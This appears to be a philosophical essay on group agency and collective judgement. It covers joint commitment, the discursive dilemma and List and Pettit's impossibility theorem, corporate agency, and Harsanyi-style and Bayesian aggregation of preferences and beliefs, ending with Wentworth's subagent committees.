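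In a trade Herodotus describes, Carthaginian merchants left their goods on an African beach, returned to their ships and sent up smoke. The local people came down, laid out gold and withdrew. If the merchants thought it too little, they went back to their ships and waited for more. Herodotus says neither side cheated, though the two never met on the beach. They evidently did not need a common life to trade, but Scheler could say that they had no contract either, since each side may have kept to the routine only in the hope of trading again. It therefore remains open whether complete strangers who trade would owe each other anything.

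Gilbert avoids Scheler's regress because she derives agreements from joint commitments rather than the reverse. As Gomez-Lavin and Rachar explain, she treats a promise as a special kind of joint commitment and holds that obligations are part of any joint commitment. Heinrich and Andrea therefore don't need a second commitment to honour the first. One can still ask why expressing readiness to each other should bind them, but Gilbert takes this as basic, as Reinach does with promising.

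*Genealogy of collective intentionality* likens joint commitment to the solidarity that Scheler finds in life-communities and collective persons. The comparison helps up to a point, because in both cases people answer to one another and not only to themselves. But two strangers can make a joint commitment in a moment and release each other just as quickly. Nobody enters or leaves a family that way, and Scheler thought solidarity existed before anyone made a decision.

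One version of the regress applies more directly to Gilbert's account. Before Heinrich and Andrea can express readiness to each other, they must understand what counts as expressing it. If this always depended on a convention, such as the meaning of "Shall we?", there would have to be a joint commitment before the first joint commitment, because Gilbert thinks a convention is something people jointly accept. To avoid this, she needs some expressions of readiness that work without any convention. There probably are some, as when two strangers on a narrow path fall into step, catch each other's eye and slow down for each other.

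Even these strangers must see one another as possible partners. Searle similarly argues at the end of his 1990 essay that people can intend together only if they already have a sense of others as candidates for cooperation. This is close to Scheler's claim that agreement presupposes community. But each person could have this sense on her own, as Scheler's Crusoe does, before there is any community for her to belong to.

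## Group judgements that differ from the members' judgements

Ruth and Tom can discuss the colour of their house until they both accept the answer. A court often has to rule while its judges still disagree, so it needs a way to turn several opinions into one. If three judges vote on a single yes-or-no question, there is always a majority, but problems can arise when they have to answer several connected questions.

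In the contract case, the law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q). All three judges reason correctly, but they interpret the evidence differently. Judge 3, for example, thinks the contract was invalid, but that the defendant would have broken it if it had been valid.

| | Contract? (P) | Broken? (Q) | Liable? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
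| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote only on liability, but he has to pay if they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this pattern in 1986, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox.

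If the court lets the majority decide every question, it will hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that he is not liable. No judge holds all three views. The combination arises because different majorities accept P and Q, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem a discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group that gives reasons for its decisions. Such a group can follow the majority on each question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

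In their other, more extreme example, three workers own a company together and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each point has two supporters. If the workers settle each point by majority vote and then draw the conclusion, they will give up the pay rise even though all of them wanted to keep it.

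### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules fails in the same way as majority voting. Mongin (2018) describes this result in *Judgment Aggregation* as the first of a long list of such theorems.

An aggregation rule, in their sense, takes the set of judgements that each member holds and returns a set of judgements for the group. They assume that there are at least two members, and that the propositions under discussion include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negations of these. They want the group's judgements to meet three standards, which they assume the members' judgements already meet:

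- Completeness: for every proposition under discussion, the set contains either the proposition or its negation.
- Consistency: the set never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: the set contains every proposition under discussion that follows logically from others in the set.

They also place three conditions on the rule itself:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgements that meet the three standards.
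- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members exchange their sets of judgements, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule can satisfy these three conditions and always give the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgements.

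The court is enough to prove it for three members. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, Judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and Judges 2 and 3 accept "not both". If N(X) is the number of judges who accept X, then

N(P) = N(Q) = N(¬(P ∧ Q)) = 2.

Systematicity requires the court's response to a proposition to depend only on which judges accept it. Anonymity makes the identity of those judges irrelevant, so only their number counts. The three propositions have the same number of supporters, so the court must accept all of them or none.

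Suppose the court accepts P, Q and "not both P and Q". P and Q together entail "P and Q", so by deductive closure the court accepts that as well, and contradicts itself.

Suppose instead that the court accepts none of them. By completeness, it must then accept the opposite of each, including "not P" and "P and Q". But "P and Q" entails P, so the court accepts both P and "not P" and contradicts itself again.

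The proof extends to courts of other sizes. For a larger odd number, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support remains equal. With an even number, half the judges may accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation, and the rule must then treat these two propositions alike.

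The proof also applies to rules other than majority voting, such as one that requires two thirds of the votes, or even one that always sides with the minority. But the theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee for every possible set of opinions, not how often members of actual courts and committees hold opinions that cause problems.

### Ways out and what they cost

List and Pettit describe six ways to avoid the result, each of which gives up one of the conditions or standards.

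A group might give up universal domain and hope that its members' opinions are sufficiently alike. Suppose we can arrange the members in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is on the winning side of every majority vote. The group's judgements therefore match hers, and they are consistent because hers are. Our three judges cannot form such a line. Each judge disagrees with both of the others on some one proposition, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might bring their opinions closer together, but they have to rule even if it doesn't.

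Giving up anonymity is simpler. The court could adopt the presiding judge's opinion whenever the votes conflict. List and Pettit think many companies work somewhat like this, with directors who keep the company's position coherent until the shareholders revolt. The drawback is that the group's view may then be only the view of whoever is in charge.

A group could also give up completeness and accept a proposition only if a large enough majority does. Suppose there are *k* propositions, counting each together with its negation, and the group accepts one only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members do. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects any given proposition that the group accepts, so at least one member accepts all of them. Her judgements are consistent, so the group's are too. In our case *k* is three, so acceptance takes more than two thirds of the judges, which means all three.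 The court would have no opinion about the contract, the breach or the liability, and so could not reach a verdict.

List and Pettit rule out letting a group contradict itself or ignore what follows from its own judgements, because either would leave it without views it could act on.

That leaves systematicity, which is the easiest condition to doubt. The law makes liability depend on the contract and the breach, so it is odd to insist that a court treat all three in the same way. In premise-based voting, the judges vote only on the contract and the breach, and deduce liability from the results. This keeps the court's judgements consistent and lets the court explain its verdict to the parties. But it can overrule the majority on liability, the question that the parties care about most. It also requires agreement on which propositions are the premises. The law settles this for a court, but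 other groups may disagree about it. A member of a promotions committee may be surer that a candidate doesn't deserve promotion than she is about any of the criteria, and so conclude that the candidate must fail one of them.

Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 2 believes that there was a contract but that the defendant owes nothing. If she votes honestly, he has to pay. If she also votes against the contract, the court finds by two votes to one that there was none, and he is not liable. When the judges vote directly on liability, an honest vote is the best way for her to get the outcome she wants. A judge who cares only that the court gets each premise right has no reason to lie under premise-based voting. But if Judges 2 and 3 both care only about the outcome, they will reject both premises and the defendant will not be liable, just as if the court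 had voted on liability alone. The court will then officially record that there was no contract and no breach, although two of the three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach.

Another option is sequential priority. The court takes up the questions one at a time and keeps its earlier answers fixed. If those answers already settle a question, the court adopts the answer that follows from them, however the judges would have voted. Its judgements are then always consistent, but they depend on the order of the questions.

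| Order of questions | Contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability, contract, breach | Yes | No | No |
| Liability, breach, contract | No | Yes | No |

These three results match the opinions of Judges 1, 2 and 3. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which judge's opinion becomes the court's.

The judges could instead vote on every question separately, with the court answering yes only if they all do and no otherwise. All the judges accept liability exactly when they all accept both the contract and the breach, so the court never contradicts itself. But a single judge can block a yes on any question, and here the court would deny both the contract and the breach even though two judges accept each.

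Even this solution fails when the connections between the propositions are rich enough. Among rules that decide each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone and respect unanimous votes, the only one that then keeps a group consistent is dictatorship, in which one member's judgements always prevail. Mongin calls this result the canonical theorem of the field.

Another approach comes from research on combining conflicting sources of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes distance-based procedures, the simplest of which choose the consistent set of judgements that differs from the members' answers in the fewest places. If we count only the contract and the breach, accepting both differs from the judges' answers in two places and every other set differs in more, so the defendant is liable. If we also count liability,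 accepting all three differs in four places, but so does adopting Judge 2's set or Judge 3's, and the procedure ends in a three-way tie. The group must therefore still decide which questions to count, as it had to when choosing its premises.

### From consistency to agency

A group can face the dilemma even when it votes on the questions months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes. In June, another majority commits it to spending more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the members all agree that the party must not borrow, but are split in the same way as the judges, so that most of them oppose cutting other spending. The party then has to either make spending cuts that most members reject or break a promise that most members still support. The January and June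 votes work like premises because they are on the record, even though nobody decided to treat them that way.

List and Pettit build their theory of group agents on cases like this. The main steps are as follows:

1. An agent has to keep its judgements reasonably consistent over time, or it can't act on them.
2. A group that follows the majority on every proposition cannot guarantee this.
3. So a group that wants to be a reliable agent must be prepared to hold some judgements that most of its members reject.
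4. Its judgement on a proposition is then not a function of its members' judgements on that proposition.

Two courts that use premise-based voting illustrate the last step. The first consists of our three judges. In the second, one judge accepts both premises and the other two reject both. Each court would split one to two against liability if the judges voted on it directly, but under premise-based voting the first court finds the defendant liable and the second does not. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about liability could not work out either court's verdict.

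This refutes Quinton's summary view of group belief, but not supervenience, since anyone who has all the ballots and knows the rule can calculate the verdict. The objection in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* is therefore serious. List and Pettit have shown that we can't infer a group's judgement from its members' opinions one proposition at a time, but this leaves open whether their opinions as a whole can explain it.

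A group's result can be more than a summary of its members' views even if the group is not an agent. Suppose a website recommends a restaurant if most reviewers think the food is good and most think the prices are fair. It may recommend a restaurant that most reviewers would not recommend. The reviewers have never met, have no common goal and do not act on the recommendation.

Pettit thinks a group agent needs more than consistent judgements. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), he holds that its members must have organised themselves to act flexibly as their goals require. They must accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice they construct together, and the group can then make commitments and keep them. The reviewers clearly don't meet these conditions, but the party could.

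An authorised spokesperson resembles the representative through whom, according to Hobbes, a multitude becomes one person. A group that always follows such a person has no votes to combine, so the discursive dilemma does not arise for it. List and Pettit's argument therefore applies best to groups without a ruler. If only one person's judgements count, the group's agency seems to be just hers, exercised with other people's help.

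### French's boardroom

Long before anyone proved a theorem about judgement aggregation, the American philosopher Peter French argued that companies can act intentionally, in a 1979 article and then in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He relied on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and levels of authority, together with rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's. These rules include the corporation's established policies.

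French imagines three oil company executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They have many reports from lower offices on matters such as finance and law. The people who wrote the reports may have had private motives, but revising and combining the reports on the way up dilutes these motives. The executives then vote to join. Because the company's structure authorises the vote, we can redescribe it as the company deciding to join. If the decision also carries out the company's policy, French thinks the company did it for reasons of its own.

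French borrows the idea of redescription from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. A man who flips a switch may also alert a burglar. He flips the switch intentionally but doesn't alert the burglar intentionally, although there is only one action. Similarly, French thinks one event can be both three people voting for their own reasons and a company joining a cartel for its reasons.

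French explains how the acts of particular people come to count as the company's, which the theorem doesn't. But his account gives no reason to expect that the company's view will ever differ from the executives'. If all three want to join the cartel for the profits, and the company's policy is to seek profit, talk of the company's reasons seems only to repeat theirs. List and Pettit provide the missing reason by showing that a group with consistent policies will sometimes have to decide against the wishes of most of the people who run it.

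Critics have objected that actual decisions often bypass the official chart. This is a problem for French if the structure is the written one. Suppose the chief executive settles everything over lunch with a friend and the board signs afterwards. On the chart, the board still decides, and French could say that the company has decided, since the signature is what counts in law. But then the company's decision is a formality, like a monarch's assent to a bill. If the company's decision is supposed to explain what the company does, we need to look at how its people actually reach decisions and whether they let its earlier commitments constrain them.

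### Ludwig's reply

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich used the example of a court to argue that we cannot analyse everything a group does in terms of what individuals do. In his example, three judges can convict a defendant only if there was a valid contract, a breach and due process. Each judge rejects a different condition, so each thinks the defendant should go free. But a majority accepts each condition, so the court's procedure requires it to convict him. Himmelreich concluded that the conviction must have an agent besides the three judges.

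Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, replies that this argument uses "finds him guilty" in two senses. Each judge finds the defendant not guilty in her own opinion of the evidence, while the court makes an official finding of guilt, which changes his legal position. The two can differ even without a vote, since an innocent man may be legally guilty after a wrongful conviction. No judge could make the official finding alone, whatever her opinion, because the procedure requires three judges.

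In Ludwig's analysis, the conviction is one event with three agents. It does not follow that Judge 1 convicted the defendant, because that would imply she did it alone. Similarly, if four people lift a piano together, none of them can truthfully say "I lifted the piano".

Himmelreich also argued that the court convicts intentionally although no judge intends a conviction. Ludwig thinks every judge does. Before voting, each judge intends that they all convict if every condition has a majority and that they all acquit otherwise. Once the votes are in, each intends that they all convict, though she still thinks the evidence is too weak. This is no more irrational than agreeing to toss a coin for the last piece of cake and then handing it to the winner.

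This account, based only on the three judges' opinions, their intentions and a procedure, convincingly explains how they can together reach a verdict that none of them would have chosen. French's executives seem to be in the same position, since they intend their vote to commit the company.

Companies last longer than panels of judges, and their staff come and go. In a review with the same title as Ludwig's book, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman says that Ludwig aims to show the continuities between two people painting a house and what we call the agency of a corporation or a state. Ludwig's main tool is the idea of a status role, which he also uses in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017). A banknote can work as money because people accept it as money. A treasurer's role also depends on acceptance, but she performs it through her own intentional actions. When she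 signs a cheque, the company pays, because people accept that whoever holds her post can pay on its behalf. Her successor can do the same next year, and we don't need to suppose that the company has beliefs or goals besides those of the people involved.

But Ludwig's analysis leaves room for List and Pettit's view. Himmelreich had also used a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China control a body by sending one another signals in a pattern that reproduces the workings of a human mind. In the example, the body butters some toast. Ludwig grants for the sake of argument that anything organised in the right way has a mind. He says that the whole system is then an individual agent, and that the sentence "it is buttering toast" is about that agent. On his account, it is irrelevant that the agent's parts are people, just as what a man's molecules are doing is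 irrelevant to whether he is having breakfast.

List and Pettit hold the kind of theory that Ludwig grants here, in which it doesn't matter what an agent consists of. If a company is organised in the right way, "the company raised its prices" may be about a single agent whose parts are people. In that case, an analysis of what several people do together doesn't apply. Ludwig has shown that the court's verdict does not require a further agent. Some companies and parties may still be agents, depending on how they are organised and whether the right organisation is enough to make a group an agent.

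### Are the members only following a rule?

A court is a poor example of the kind of organisation List and Pettit need. The law supplies the rule and the judges supply the votes, so a clerk could work out the verdict mechanically. If the judges adopt premise-based voting, their consistency comes from the rule. The court neither notices that it is about to contradict itself nor has a chance to prevent it.

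The party in September has no formula of this kind. Its members might take a trial vote on the cuts, see that the result conflicts with what the party has already announced, and then discuss what to give up. They might accept the cuts, abandon the extra defence spending or decide that they can borrow after all. List and Pettit recommend a procedure like this, in which a group checks each new vote against its record. The group then changes its judgements because they conflict, and which ones it changes depends on the circumstances. This is more like what a person does when she finds that her plans conflict.

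The sceptic will answer that it is the members who notice the conflict and argue about it. That is true, but a person notices things through the activity of neurons, and we still say that the person noticed. The comparison only partly helps List and Pettit. Unlike neurons, the members of the party have opinions about tax, know what the party has promised and want it to look trustworthy. These attitudes can explain what the party does, so it is less clear that we also need to attribute attitudes to the party itself.

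List and Pettit could respond that an explanation in terms of the party is often better than one in terms of its members. A shipbuilder who wants to know whether the party will order new frigates can reason from its promises without knowing who sits on its committees. An explanation that lists each member's opinions would be out of date as soon as somebody resigned, but her prediction may hold even if half the members leave and others replace them, as long as the newcomers also treat the party's record as binding.

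How well this works depends on whether the members vote honestly. If they misreport their views to win each vote, the party's recorded reasons may be ones that hardly anyone believes. The shipbuilder would then do better to find out who controls the most votes. It seems to follow that a group can be more or less of an agent, and that the same party may be more of one in years when its members vote more honestly.

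The shipbuilder may also only need to treat the party as if it were an agent. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) challenges List and Pettit's realism and proposes that group agency is a fiction. For prediction alone, a useful fiction would serve her as well as a real agent. A realist has to add that such predictions are the only evidence we ever have when we credit something with goals. But most of us think we have more evidence in our own case, since we are aware of deciding.

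*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Tomasello's experiment-based work on how humans came to coordinate their intentions. Experiments are relevant to part of the dispute because they could show whether committee members feel bound by decisions they voted against, and whether they revise earlier decisions when these conflict. They would be less useful for deciding whether a group that behaves like an agent is an agent.

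### A different kind of whole from Scheler's

If List and Pettit are right, some groups are more than the sum of their members, but in a much more modest way than Scheler's collective persons, because the members come before the group. Three people who had never belonged to anything could, in principle, form opinions, agree on a rule and so create a group whose judgements differ from theirs. For Scheler, such a group is only a society, not a collective person.

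The theory has more in common with Wundt's creative synthesis. When the three workers give up their pay rise, the company holds a judgement that none of them holds, though we can understand it from their opinions and their rule. Wundt had trouble saying what combines the thoughts of separate people, but here a procedure combines them. If we know what each worker thinks, we can also predict the outcome before the votes are counted, which Wundt did not expect to be possible for the more complicated products of the mind. The company's judgement also differs from hearing a row of beats in that nobody has to experience the whole.

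The argument doesn't rely on shared experience either. In *Three Kinds of Collective Attitudes* (2014), List distinguishes three kinds of attitude: aggregate attitudes, such as the result of an opinion poll; common attitudes, which the members all hold and know that they all hold; and corporate attitudes, which belong to a group agent. The workers' decision is corporate but not common, since none of them agrees with it. The parents' grief is common in something like his sense, but it doesn't make them a group agent. Scheler expects a collective person to have both shared experience and the capacity to act as a group.

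The workers' company is also a problem for Scheler's claim that a society's common will is a fiction, because the company's decision is not even the majority's choice. He could still call the common will a fiction, but he would need to explain how a will the members supposedly invented can regularly override their actual wishes. He could probably answer, as Ludwig does, that the members also wish to keep to their procedure.

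The two theories also pick out different groups. Siemens, which Scheler's conditions exclude, is a good candidate for a group agent on List and Pettit's account, since it has goals, keeps records and can correct its plans when they conflict. Partitioned Poland is a poor candidate. If the Poles had set up a secret assembly with a consistent programme, List and Pettit could have counted the assembly as an agent, but Scheler would have said that the nation was already a collective person.

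## When many preferences and beliefs can be those of one decision-maker

To act on its judgements, a group also needs preferences among its options and some view of how likely each is to succeed. A secret assembly of Poles with a consistent programme, for example, would still have had to decide what to do first and how much to stake on a war that might never come.

Economists have an exact test of whether a chooser's preferences and beliefs fit together. They assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and each possible state of the world a probability. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. A chooser passes if, for some assignment of utilities and probabilities, she always picks the option with the highest expected utility. A company can pass just as a person can, because the test concerns only choices.

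### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three workers own a company together and have some money to spend. They can raise wages, buy a machine or pay off a debt.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Wages | Machine | Debt |
| Worker 2 | Machine | Debt | Wages |
| Worker 3 | Debt | Wages | Machine |

Workers 1 and 3 prefer higher wages to the machine, Workers 1 and 2 prefer the machine to paying off the debt, and Workers 2 and 3 prefer paying off the debt to higher wages. Each worker's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No utilities can represent these preferences, because wages would need a higher number than the machine, the machine a higher number than the debt, and the debt a higher number than wages. The company could also lose money. If it has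 settled on wages, a majority would pay a small fee to switch to the debt, another to switch to the machine, and a third to return to wages.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. Suppose a rule must turn every possible combination of the members' rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. We might also require that the group prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how the members rank those two. Only a dictatorship meets both requirements. The later result for groups that judge connected propositions is similar.

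The second demand is easier to give up. If each worker gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, the totals always yield a consistent ranking, although here it is a three-way tie. Whether wages beat the machine may then depend on where a worker ranks the debt. But where she ranks the debt can indicate how strongly she prefers wages to the machine, which her ranking of those two alone does not show.

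### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Choices under risk are a better guide to strength of preference. Suppose Worker 1 is indifferent between getting the machine for certain and taking a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of higher wages and a 30 per cent chance of paying off the debt. If we set her utility at 1 for wages and 0 for the debt, the machine must have a utility of 0.7. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has utilities of this kind.

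Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this idea to groups. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, suppose that the members and the group all have such utilities, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility *u* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

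*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, no weight has to be negative. Economists call such requirements Pareto conditions, after Vilfredo Pareto.

The proof starts from the assumption that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Its utility for a lottery can therefore depend only on the utility the lottery gives each member. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for the two, and the group's must also be halfway between its own. The same holds for a biased coin, with the averages weighted by its probabilities. So whenever the members' utilities are averaged, the group's utility must average in the same way, which is possible only if it is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant.

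Suppose Worker 2's utilities are 1 for the machine, 0.6 for the debt and 0 for wages, while Worker 3's are 1 for the debt, 0.2 for wages and 0 for the machine. With equal weights, the machine scores 1.7, the debt 1.6 and wages 1.2. The ranking is no longer circular, and the company buys the machine although two of the three workers would rather have higher wages.

This single decision-maker is a sum in an exact sense, because the company gets all its preferences by adding up the workers' utilities. That adding up is how it passes the economists' test, whereas List and Pettit based their argument for group agents on group judgements that are not a tally of the members' judgements. Scheler denied that a collective person is a sum, so he would not have accepted such a company as a collective person, however rational its choices.

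The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Worker 2's utilities could run from 0 to 100 instead, since her choices would be the same, and "equal weights" would then give her a hundred times as much influence. We can't learn from her choices alone how her gains compare with other people's. Harsanyi used the theorem to justify utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) notes that this step is debatable, because the utilities we infer from someone's choices between lotteries may not faithfully measure her well-being.

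### A duel at dawn

Harsanyi's members all face the same lotteries, so they agree about the probabilities. People often don't. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing (which is fatal) and 0 to not fighting. Each also believes that he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning. At exactly 85 per cent, each man's expected utility from the duel is

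0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1.

Both therefore want to fight. But suppose we give them equal weights and use a single probability *p* that the first man wins. The total is then

*p*(1 − 5) + (1 − *p*)(−5 + 1) = −4,

whatever *p* is, because one man wins and the other dies in either case. A man with these utilities should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and they cannot both have such a good chance. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win. If the group must want whatever both men want, it has to favour the duel, but a group that adds up their utilities using one probability has to reject it.

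In general, changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the first man also cares about a watch that means nothing to the second, and the second cares about a ring that means nothing to the first. The second man is indifferent between any two bets with only the watch at stake, so by the Pareto condition the group must rank such bets as the first man does. If the first man's utility has any weight in the group's utility, the group must share his probabilities. By the same reasoning about the ring, the group must share the second man's probabilities if his utility has any weight. It can't share both men's probabilities when they differ, so it must give one of the men no weight.

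Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general version of this result. Under weak Pareto conditions, the group must adopt the utilities and probabilities of a single member, the dictator. A stronger condition requires the group to side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects. No rule can meet it, since even a dictatorship ignores the other members whenever the dictator is indifferent. Mongin assumed, roughly, that no member's utilities or probabilities are a mixture of the others'. Without this assumption, rules other than dictatorship may be possible.

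Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that letting a group sometimes have no opinion does little to avoid the problem. He allows people to take many probabilities seriously, some more than others, and to leave two options unranked when these probabilities favour different options. The group still has to ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. So the problem can arise even when people have very similar views and their best estimates differ only slightly.

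*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that a group not rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does. Under this requirement and the Pareto condition, the group can respect every member only if they all assign the same single probability to each event.

### What to give up

Most of the proposed repairs weaken the Pareto condition. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the condition treats agreement for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity, the same as agreement for shared reasons. In Dietrich's example, all the citizens of a state want to leave a union, some because they think independence will open the country to the world and others because they think it will isolate the country.

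Gilboa and his colleagues apply the condition only when the members agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to a choice. They prove that a group meets this restricted condition exactly when its utilities and probabilities are both weighted sums of its members'. With equal weights, the gentlemen's group gives each man an even chance of winning and rejects the duel. Gilboa and his colleagues claim only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

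*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), excludes fewer agreements. It counts a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone, so it excludes the preference for the duel. They treat beliefs and tastes differently because they hold that only beliefs can be mistaken. Another repair, in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), gives the group a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

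Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may agree only because they have not shared what they know. If they pooled their information, they might all prefer something else, but the restricted condition would still require the group to adopt their original preference.

Dietrich raises a different problem, about how a group learns. In his version of the duel, the second man doesn't mind dying. The first man will win if he is stronger, but the second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon. Both men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon.

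| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Group's average before the news | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| That average, updated | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Average of the men's updated probabilities | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |

Each man updates correctly by ruling out the third possibility and scaling up his probabilities for the other two in proportion. But the second man must scale his up much more than the first, so averaging after the news gives a different result from averaging before it. The group averages the men's new beliefs and rejects the duel, which now has an expected utility of −0.19. If it had updated its own earlier beliefs instead, the expected utility would be 0.08 and it would favour the duel. A group like this can't reliably stick to a plan,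 and someone who knows how it forms its beliefs could offer it a series of bets that guarantees it a loss.

Dietrich proves that a group can avoid this by adding its members' utilities but multiplying their probabilities. The group raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to total 1. It then gets the same result whether it rules out a possibility before or after multiplying. If there are at least three possible states, and we assume continuity and a very weak Pareto condition that applies only when the members agree on every probability, no other kind of rule makes a group rational both in what it prefers and in how it learns. One drawback is that if any member with a positive weight considers something impossible, the group must too.

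We can also keep the full Pareto condition and give up the single decision-maker. If we add up what each of the original gentlemen expects by his own estimate, the total is 0.2, which favours the duel. This respects what both men want, but it relies on two incompatible estimates, so the group has no view of its own about who will win. That may be enough to settle a quarrel between two adults, but an agent has to represent how things are. To be one agent, a group must therefore sometimes refuse what all its members want, whereas List and Pettit's groups only had to be ready to overrule most of them.

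### A committee of vetoes

Harsanyi and Mongin assume that the group has a preference, or is indifferent, between any two options. John Wentworth, who works on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, considered groups with gaps in their preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he describes a committee that chooses a pizza and changes it only if nobody objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't trade one topping for the other. An ordinary utility function can't capture this, because if the two toppings had equal utility, the committee would swap them in either direction.

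Nobody can exploit this committee the way someone could exploit the three workers. Every change it pays for benefits at least one member and harms neither, so no series of such changes can lead back to the start.

Wentworth's main claim is the converse, that if preferences over a finite number of options never go in a circle, they can always be described as the preferences of a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The minimum number of members equals what mathematicians call the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. The mathematics of orderings supports this claim, but only for choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectures that something similar holds for committees whose members also have probabilities, but calls this a wide-open problem.

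Wentworth also suggests that human beings often behave like such committees, with subagents that negotiate over what to do. The theorem can't establish this, because a committee and a single hesitant person could make the same choices. One reader objected that a subagent theory of the mind should mean more than that people have gaps in their preferences. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution would find efficient behaviour more easily if it worked with real subagents.

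His other example is a financial market. He argues that it has no utility function because what it does depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders. Another reader reported that a search of the economics literature found no general proof of this.

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members have reason to sign away their vetoes. They make themselves the committee, with these utilities:

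| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They receive a few random offers to replace their pizza. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David refuses. They may therefore end up with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could agree that John will sometimes accept the switch from mushroom to anchovy and David will sometimes accept the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the two probabilities correctly, they will end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only net change will be that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If that happens one time in ten, each of them gains 0.1 on average.

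Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single one. They don't claim full rigour, and the argument depends on important assumptions. John and David must expect the same offers, since otherwise there may be no probabilities that suit them both. The argument also assumes that they plan ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. Finally, someone must hold David to the agreement when he has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have kept their vetoes since 1945, presumably in part because no one could enforce a deal of this kind.

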